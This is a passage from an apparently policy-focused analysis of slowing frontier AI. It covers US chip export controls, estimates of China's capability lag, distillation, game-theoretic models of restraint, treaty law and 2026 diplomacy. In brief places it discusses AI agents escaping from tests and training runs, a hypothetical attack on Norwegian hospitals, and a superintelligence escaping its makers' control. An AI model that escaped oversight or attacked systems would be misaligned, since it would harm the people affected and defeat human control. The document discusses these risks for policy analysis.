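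The limit equals the full computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 100 days, that many chips could complete a training run of about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one-eightieth the size of Grok 4's training run. Linked data centres count as one, but a Chinese company might still rent small amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers. That would be useful for running models but much less useful for one big training run.

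The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre operator needs permission to start using them for a restricted customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what social network users see.

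Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because US officials think chips sent there are more likely to reach unauthorised users. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

#### How much have the controls slowed China?

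Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main limit is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Chinese manufacturers can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can.

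Huawei got around the export controls in 2024 and 2025 by stockpiling and smuggling foreign components, and its best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. But smuggling probably can't close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

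American sales would make a bigger difference. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips approved by May would have roughly matched Huawei's output for the year. Exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls.

Chinese companies can still train large models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but on paper it could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers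 will probably prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, and pay more when they have to use domestic ones.

The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from Tech Buzz China, examines this claim. If it is true, export controls have made large-scale training in China slower and more expensive but have not prevented it. The controls probably do more to limit how many big runs and experiments Chinese companies can carry out, and how many customers they can serve.

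Controls on chip exports to China may do little to slow AI worldwide. As long as Nvidia has a backlog, the chips China doesn't get go to other customers, many of them American frontier developers.

### Countries without large clusters

Most of the large AI data centres that Epoch tracks are in the United States, and most countries have none. Companies in those countries can rent good chips from a foreign cloud provider without paying for a building and a power supply. But the provider, or the government that regulates it, can cut off access, as happened to Chinese customers in November.

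Companies and governments can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Running or adapting such a model takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that more people are using open-weight models that need relatively little computing power, and that Chinese chips already run some popular ones. A country that relies on these models can do a lot with AI, but its capabilities depend on what developers elsewhere release.

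Some governments build their own computing capacity. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), China's programme aimed for 300 exaFLOP (3 × 10²⁰ FLOP) per second in 2025, with data centres in the west of the country serving the richer east. The target is measured in 32-bit arithmetic, so it isn't directly comparable with the H100 figures above. India subsidises access to tens of thousands of chips for its researchers and start-ups, and the European Union plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Programmes like India's divide their chips among many users, so their totals are a poor guide to the largest model anyone could train.

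Hosting a large data centre doesn't make a country a frontier developer either. Epoch projects that a site in the United Arab Emirates will have the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. The Emirati company G42 owns it, but OpenAI is the listed user. Microsoft is the listed user of a smaller site in Portugal.

These countries' failure to train a frontier model isn't restraint, because restraint means being able to go ahead and choosing not to, as with states that could build nuclear weapons but haven't. A government without the chips may be eager to compete, and its programme could speed up as soon as it can buy or rent enough of them. Likewise, a leading developer waiting for Nvidia's chips can start training when they arrive, whether or not its safety work is ready.

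## What would slowing down cost, and would rivals overtake?

Slowing down would delay any benefits from the next models, even if every developer slowed down together. If only one country slowed down, it might also lose its lead.

### Lives and money

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, provided it doesn't kill us. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

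In his simplest model, the average person alive today has 40 more years to live. Superintelligence raises that to about 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If building it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

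Delaying launch gives researchers time to make it safer, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best wait is between zero and a few years. He favours an early launch if safety research is so slow that waiting helps little, or so fast that a short wait is enough. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use. This is a reason to keep the ability to stop later rather than slow down today.

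His timing models overstate how many people would die during a short wait. In the models, one person in 40 dies each year, so the average person has 40 years left. The actual toll is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive now are young enough to survive the next few years. If the risk of catastrophe at launch is 20%, a year's wait would have to cut that risk by about two percentage points at the models' death rate to save more lives than are lost in the meantime, but by only about 0.6 points at the actual rate.

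Bostrom also counts only people already alive. If future generations matter too, extinction is a far greater loss, and he notes that his 2003 work showed how even very long delays could then be justified. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he leaves out important factors that a full judgement would have to include.

Carlsmith grants that delay has downsides for people alive today. But he argues that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it slows down, and that anyone who rejects restraint even then has in effect adopted the policy "our plan is to die". He wants governments to start now on building the means to stop, in case the evidence of danger gets stronger. Bostrom's late pause would need much the same means, so the two disagree more about how fast to go today than about how to prepare.

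Bostrom expects the old and the sick to have the most to gain from an early AI launch. But whether they support one also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, finds the case for speed "abhorrent" and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

The economic cost depends on which activities stop. If a company's revenue doubles every year and all its products arrive six months late, its revenue at any given date is about 29% lower than it would have been. A pause in training alone should cost less, because companies can keep selling existing models and use their training chips to serve customers. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so few of those chips would sit idle.

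Some customers might switch to Chinese models. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The next day China's Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a capable model at less than a tenth of the price (Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, expects that slowing down would hurt American developers but that the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

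### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Most American opponents of a slowdown say that China would carry on. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). A month later he argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). The White House's AI plan is called "Winning the Race", and Trump has promised not to rein the technology in. But 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which would help China catch up.

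Beijing's published plans also favour growth. The China scholar Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that China's national programmes aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government. That is a different goal from building the most capable model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China accepts being a year or two behind on models while it tries to win on factories, robots and weapons. If so, Beijing might give up less by agreeing to limit frontier models than Washington assumes, though it would have little reason to slow the rest of its AI industry.

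Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's frontier. The second figure matters more for a slowdown, but it is a forecast, so nearly all published estimates are of the first.

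Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The Council on Foreign Relations reported DeepSeek's assessment of its own V4 model and a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Tom's Hardware reports a more recent comparison by Epoch.

| Who made the estimate | Date | What they compared | Chinese lag |
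|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best models on its combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek | 2026 | Its own V4 with the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Håvard Tveit Ihle, Norwegian Defence Research Establishment | Before mid-June 2026 | Scores on published tests | 4 to 6 months |
| The same | Before mid-June 2026 | Scores on tests kept private | 8 to 10 months |
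| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Open-weight Chinese models with earlier closed ones | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| US and British governments | 2026 | Kimi K3's cyber abilities | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Late 2026 | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, even unintentionally. A US government study in May found a gap similar to the one on the private tests. Most of these estimates also date a model from its public release. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimate of six or seven months.

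Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported. This much-quoted figure is based on a 39-point difference in scores from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Arena's scale is like the one used to rate chess players and has no natural zero, so a percentage of the score means very little. A 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is still close, but a chatbot that people like almost as much may be well behind at long technical tasks.

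### Distillation and drafting

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one's answers, lets a developer copy skills that someone else paid to discover through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning now takes more than half of American companies' computing resources, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one study, a small DeepSeek model scored 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model, up from 14.6% before. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

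A developer a few months behind the leader can copy methods that others have already tested, buy training data after the price has fallen, and pick up ideas from blog posts and parties. ChinaTalk calls this process "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Spies may steal some of what the developer can't get in these ways.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation shortens the American lead over China by about six and a half months. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. Subtracting the effect of distillation leaves a lead close to the one analysts observe. ChinaTalk therefore puts the gap at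 six to seven months with drafting and 13 to 14 without it. It suspects the benefit of drafting is somewhat larger, since IFP counted only distillation.

The agreement with the observed lead is encouraging, but there is little direct evidence on distillation, so IFP had to rely on cases such as DeepSeek's experiments. Chinese developers also do original work. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture and denies that they came from distillation. American companies have adopted DeepSeek's efficiency methods.

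American developers are now trying to stop the copying by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue. It also expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers must see the code and the steps the model took, and a rival can run the code to check whether it works. Agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself, is also among the skills most useful for building the next model.

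### If only the United States slowed down

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down without an agreement with China. In the first, the government limits what developers can use, such as compute or AI for AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead American companies would lose. A sixteenfold advantage in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If a rule halved the compute that American companies could use, they would lose about three months of their lead. If it cut their compute by three-quarters, they would lose about six and a half months, roughly the whole measured lead. This assumes that Chinese developers would gain as much from copying American methods and models as they do now.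 They would probably gain less, because there would be fewer new ones to copy.

In the second scenario, American developers keep building but hold each model back longer for safety testing. Suppose drafting is worth six months to China and American companies delay every release by six months. Chinese developers then go six months without new models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. Unfortunately, the policy that would least weaken America's position against China also doesn't restrain capability.

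A complete American halt would be riskier than either. Chinese developers would catch up in six or seven months if they kept learning from American models as fast as they do now, or in 13 or 14 months if they learned nothing more from them. The shorter estimate is probably closer, since they could keep copying models already on sale. MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, has likewise estimated that an American pause might gain about six months.

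Catching up is easier than overtaking. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation can keep closing the gap but makes it hard to surpass Claude. A Chinese developer that used distillation might still overtake by spending what it saved on original research, although it would still be short of chips.

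For a partial slowdown, the speed of both sides matters. If the lead is L months, and American and Chinese developers move at fractions s and c of their present speeds, the lead lasts for

L ÷ (c − s) months

An American lead of 6.5 months would last 13 months if the United States slowed to half speed and China continued at full speed. It would last 26 months if China slowed to three-quarters speed because it had less to copy, and it would never run out if China also slowed to half speed. ChinaTalk explains why China would probably slow down, whereas people who expect China to continue regardless assume it would stay at full speed.

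Astral Codex Ten argues that the kind of safety regulation under discussion in late 2025 would affect the race so little that it is unclear which side it would help. That seems right for laws that require reports and tests, but the argument doesn't apply to the Sanders and Casar pause.

### When does it pay to restrain?

Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their developers or race. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the country making the choice.

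| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other country restrains. Restraining is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average, or 1 + 3p.

If racing alone has a payoff of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, where p is the chance that the other country restrains. Restraint is at least as good when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, so when p is at least 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both countries would prefer to restrain together, and each races only because it doubts the other will restrain.

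If a country gets 5 from racing alone, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is one point better than restraint whatever the other country does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both showed restraint.

The choice between 3 and 5 depends mostly on beliefs about AI risk. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence may escape its makers' control will see little value in building it alone, since the winner would then lose control along with everyone else, and so is in the assurance game. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be controllable and militarily decisive will value building it alone more than mutual safety, and so is in the prisoner's dilemma. If two governments hold different beliefs, one would honour an agreement that the other would break.

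In the assurance game, verification helps by giving each country good reason to believe the other is restraining itself. That isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country would race even if it were certain of the other's restraint. Inspectors must also catch a cheater early enough for the other country to respond. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of catching the other in time and racing too, so that both get 2. Secretly racing alone is now worth 3.5, the average of 5 and 2, and restraining against a cheater is worth 1.5. Restraint is then worth choosing once the other country is at least 50% likely to restrain itself, the same threshold as in the assurance game.

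The United States is ahead of China, however, and a leader can restrain alone for a few months without losing its lead, so a payoff of 1 is too low for a short American slowdown. If ChinaTalk is right and restraining alone is worth more than 2 to the United States, then in the version where racing alone has a payoff of 3, the United States should restrain whatever China does.

### Evidence that would change the answer

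In the autumn of 2026, it became harder for Chinese developers to distil American models, and from 19 November US export rules restricted their use of rented chips abroad. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. A source told Reuters that defences against distillation were partly to blame for the delay and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

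These sources are anonymous, and a developer that is behind schedule may find it convenient to blame Washington. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on the record that the company would train its models more slowly and update them later (Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*).

The effects of losing distillation will be hard to separate from those of losing chips. Chan expects the loss of distillation to show first, because it affects post-training, and the loss of chips to show in the large pretraining runs behind flagship models (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). An American slowdown would differ somewhat from both, because Chinese developers might keep their access to American models but have fewer new ones to copy.

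If the gap on private tests grows well beyond its present level during 2027, a unilateral slowdown would look less risky, especially if smaller models that need few chips also fall behind. It would look riskier if a Chinese company kept pace after training on Huawei's chips and without much American data. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. It would be an even worse sign for the United States if a Chinese model led private tests in some important skill before any American model had it. Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard in July, but that ranking is public, and the American and British governments judged the model to be about six months behind in cyber abilities.

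Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is too short to be much evidence, because estimates of the lead over rivals have ranged from four to 14 months. How much AI speeds up AI research matters more. If each month of research produces twice as much progress as before, a six-month lead is a much larger gap in capability, so falling six months behind would be worse.

Even good measurements of the US lead won't settle whether to slow down unless someone says how large a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible, and IFP recommends extending it to gain time to manage the risks of automated AI research. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent reason to reject limits,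 because people who worry about China can always point to its engineers or power stations, even when it lacks chips. A government could guard against this by setting a figure in advance, such as four months on private tests, and slowing down only while the lead stayed above it.

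## What does international law already require of states?

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may be, though a treaty could commit the United States and China to slow down together. Existing international law mostly concerns what people do with AI and the harm AI causes. Some of that law might still require a government to supervise its AI developers.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

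The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Parties would have to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, they would have to require testing before anyone first uses a system.

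The convention would do very little to restrain frontier development. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. Training Heron, the imaginary model that finds software flaws, would normally fall outside the convention. The exception might cover a test in which AI agents break into other people's computers, as OpenAI's did in July, because a break-in can violate privacy. Even then, the government would have to address only the harm, not the model's abilities. Article 16 only obliges governments to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban.

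A government also need not apply the convention to AI work that protects its national security interests, although that work must still comply with international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that it doesn't depend on who does the work, so it could cover a private contractor. The convention doesn't apply to national defence at all, which the European Commission (2025) says follows from the Council of Europe's Statute. Since frontier models have both civilian and military uses, a government could claim one of these exemptions for much of its AI work.

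Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the rules directly, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU says it will rely on its AI Act, so its ratification adds few obligations for developers who already have to obey that law.

### How a treaty binds a state, and how it ends

By signing a treaty, a government usually shows only that it intends to join. The state is bound once it has ratified the treaty, normally with its parliament's approval, and the treaty has entered into force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101,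 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts toward the five, but the EU isn't a member state, so at least three of the next four must come from member states. Once these conditions are met, three months must pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the last required ratification came on 15 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

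Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Its signature on the AI convention doesn't stop American companies from training larger models, because that convention sets no limit on training. The duty would matter more under a treaty that capped training runs. A signatory that encouraged its companies to rush through enormous runs before the cap took effect would arguably violate the duty. But a government can end the duty by announcing that it won't ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

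Once a treaty is in force, a party can't use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. The treaty doesn't bind states that stay out, so a developer could try moving to one of them. If a party commits a serious breach, the others may be able to suspend or end the treaty.

A party can leave the AI convention at any time and for any reason. If it gave notice on 10 March, its withdrawal would take effect on 1 July. The Biological Weapons Convention also has a three-month notice period, but a departing state must explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. For a treaty on frontier AI, three months would be a short warning, because the Colossus 2 site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about nine days. The other parties would get even that much warning only if the departing state kept to the treaty's limit until its notice period ended.

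### Why 34 senators can block an American treaty

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. The framers wanted broad support for commitments that would become national law, partly because they feared that a narrow majority might trade away another region's interests. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of the two-thirds required.

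An AI treaty would therefore need support from both parties, even after the Democratic victories of November 2026. The president has other ways to make an agreement, which international lawyers may still call a treaty:

| Form | Approval needed in Washington | What it could do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty, in the constitutional sense | Two-thirds of senators present | Bind the country, though Congress would probably have to pass a separate law to punish developers |
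| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both chambers | Bind the country, with penalties for developers in the same law |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Bind the country within powers the president already has, such as export controls |
| Political commitment | The president alone | Create expectations but no legal duty |

A congressional-executive agreement is easier to pass than a treaty, but not by as much as the table suggests, since Senate rules have usually required 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Congress used this form in 1972 to approve a temporary US-Soviet limit on missile launchers.

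With a sole executive agreement, the president could promise China that the US would hold back chip exports or share incident reports, but he couldn't make it a crime to train a model above a set size. A US arms control statute also requires either a treaty or further legislation before the government commits to limiting its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Opponents would surely invoke that statute if a limit on AI covered the Pentagon's systems.

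A later president could probably withdraw from any of these agreements without asking Congress. But a statute Congress passed to implement one would remain law until Congress repealed it, which is a good reason to put the limits on developers in a statute as well.

### Weapons made with AI's help

The biological and chemical weapons conventions contain no rules on AI, but they apply to weapons work whatever tools people use. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted uses such as medicine and industry.

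A government whose laboratory uses a language model to design a virus for war breaks the biological convention, just as it would if its scientists had worked unaided. If a company trains a general model on biology papers, nobody breaks either convention, even if the model could give the laboratory the same help. A model trained specifically to design weapons is a harder case. A state that built one for its own weapons programme would probably be developing a banned weapon. The chemical convention also forbids a state to assist "anyone" in prohibited work, which could cover supplying such a model to an armed group.

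The conventions bind states, and each state must control the people and companies on its territory through its own laws. Under the biological convention, it must take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. If a government learns that a chatbot is giving terrorists useful help with a pathogen, it may have to act, perhaps by requiring filters on the model's answers or by controlling sales of laboratory materials. It can choose the measures, and it could comply without slowing the development of the next model.

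### Must a state prevent AI from causing harm abroad?

States also have duties under customary law, which consists of practices that they generally follow because they regard them as legally required. One such duty is to prevent serious harm from crossing their borders. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for damage in Washington state caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A government must take reasonable care to prevent harm, which lawyers call due diligence, but it doesn't have to guarantee that none will occur.

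Suppose AI agents escape from an American training run and shut down hospital computers in Norway. Norway could argue that the US government knew of the danger, since agents had already escaped from tests and the heads of the companies had warned of worse. It could also cite draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles treat a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk that a state must address. They also call on a state to authorise such activities in advance, assess the risk and notify the countries likely to suffer, which for frontier AI would look a lot like licensing.

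The United States would have some good replies. The draft articles aren't a treaty, and they cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. A smelter's fumes fit that description much better than a cyberattack does. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace, and in 2015 a UN expert group listed a version of it among voluntary norms. No government seems to have claimed that training a large model is itself a violation.

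AI could cause damage through many intermediaries, such as a thief who steals a model's weights and a customer who misuses them. That makes it harder, but perhaps not impossible, to hold responsible the state where the developer trained the model. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty to prevent harm applies to greenhouse gas emissions, even though many countries contribute to the damage.

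Even if the duty applies to AI, it is more likely to require supervision than a halt. A government could probably meet it with risk assessments, decent security rules and prompt warnings to other countries. The argument for stopping a particular run would be stronger if officials had evidence that it was likely to cause a disaster and the developer lacked adequate safeguards.

Norway would also struggle to get a hearing, because the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China generally does. The UN General Assembly could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, and wouldn't need either country's consent. The opinion wouldn't bind anyone, but it would give governments that want licensing a legal argument they don't have now.

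### Export controls and trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules could hinder restraint because they generally forbid the bans and quotas that governments use to keep chips from other countries. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) applies this prohibition to exports as well as imports, and other provisions restrict discrimination between trading partners. A separate agreement covers services such as renting out computing power. China filed a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022.

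Both agreements have a security exception. Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including supplying a military establishment, war and any other "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government alone decides when the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in its 2019 ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, holding that a panel can check whether an emergency exists, though the government has wide freedom to choose its response.

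Chip controls fit the security exception fairly well because the Chinese military could use the chips, but a purely precautionary ban might not qualify. In 2022, WTO panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because they did not consider a worldwide glut of metal an emergency in international relations. A country that withheld chips because it feared losing control of superintelligence would have to show that this fear had produced something comparable to a breakdown in relations between states. It could also try the general exception for measures that protect human life.

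In practice, WTO rules are a weak obstacle. The United States appealed the metals rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so the rulings never took effect. A government that loses a case over chips could do the same.

### What governments agreed in 2026

| Step | Legally binding? | Does it restrain development? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | Apparently not | No |
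| US-China understanding on military decisions, November | Apparently not | No, it concerns military use |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | No, they advise and discuss | No |
| Leaders' call for control of frontier AI, September | No | No, though the institution it suggests might help |

The White House announced the US-China dialogue in a fact sheet after President Xi's visit to Washington. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the dialogue is for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits, and that the next exchange is due by November. The channel is for AI incidents, which the fact sheet doesn't define. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, compares the channel to a Cold War "red telephone", but it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

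A quick warning could still help if escaped agents attacked Chinese computers and Beijing suspected a deliberate American attack. The channel might also get officials used to sharing facts that a later agreement would require. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has ruled out going much further, saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The narrower version would leave out small operations. Neither version specifies what the human must do,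 so an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would count as involved despite having little control.

VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks. An oral promise between leaders can bind their countries if they intend it to, but Bessent's interview is poor evidence that Trump and Xi did. They did put a joint declaration with President Putin in writing that day, which said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding on military decisions.

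Trump also said that he and Xi both want AI regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national rules, since he has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and governments discuss its findings at the dialogue. In its first thematic brief, on 21 September 2026, the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre noted. The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, but he can't order it. The Security Council could impose limits on every UN member, as it did in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, but the United States and China can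 each veto a resolution.

Finland and Norway launched their call for control of frontier AI on the day of the panel's brief, with 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 had endorsed it by late October and describes it as a call for an international AI agency. The text itself, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), only asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. It doesn't define those thresholds or say whether development should stop when a model reaches one. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

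These countries could do more without waiting for either. In a commentary that PYMNTS summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join EU members in making access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on a common position in time for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. A large enough group might persuade an American developer to accept tests it would otherwise refuse, because losing all those customers would be expensive. But conditions that applied only to sales would leave the same gap as the EU's AI Act, because the developer could still use Heron in its own research.

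## What would a treaty limiting AI development contain?

In November 2025, MIRI, a non-profit that favours a worldwide halt, published a full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who also listed precedents for its articles and definitions, mostly from arms control. They describe many of the treaty's numbers as best guesses. In October 2026, more than two dozen academics proposed a different approach, the "hardwired pause", which would change the kind of AI chips the world makes. Other designs would stop development more briefly, or only after tests found something dangerous.

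### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before a model exists, so in practice the treaty would enforce the ban by limiting compute. Any unauthorised run above those limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

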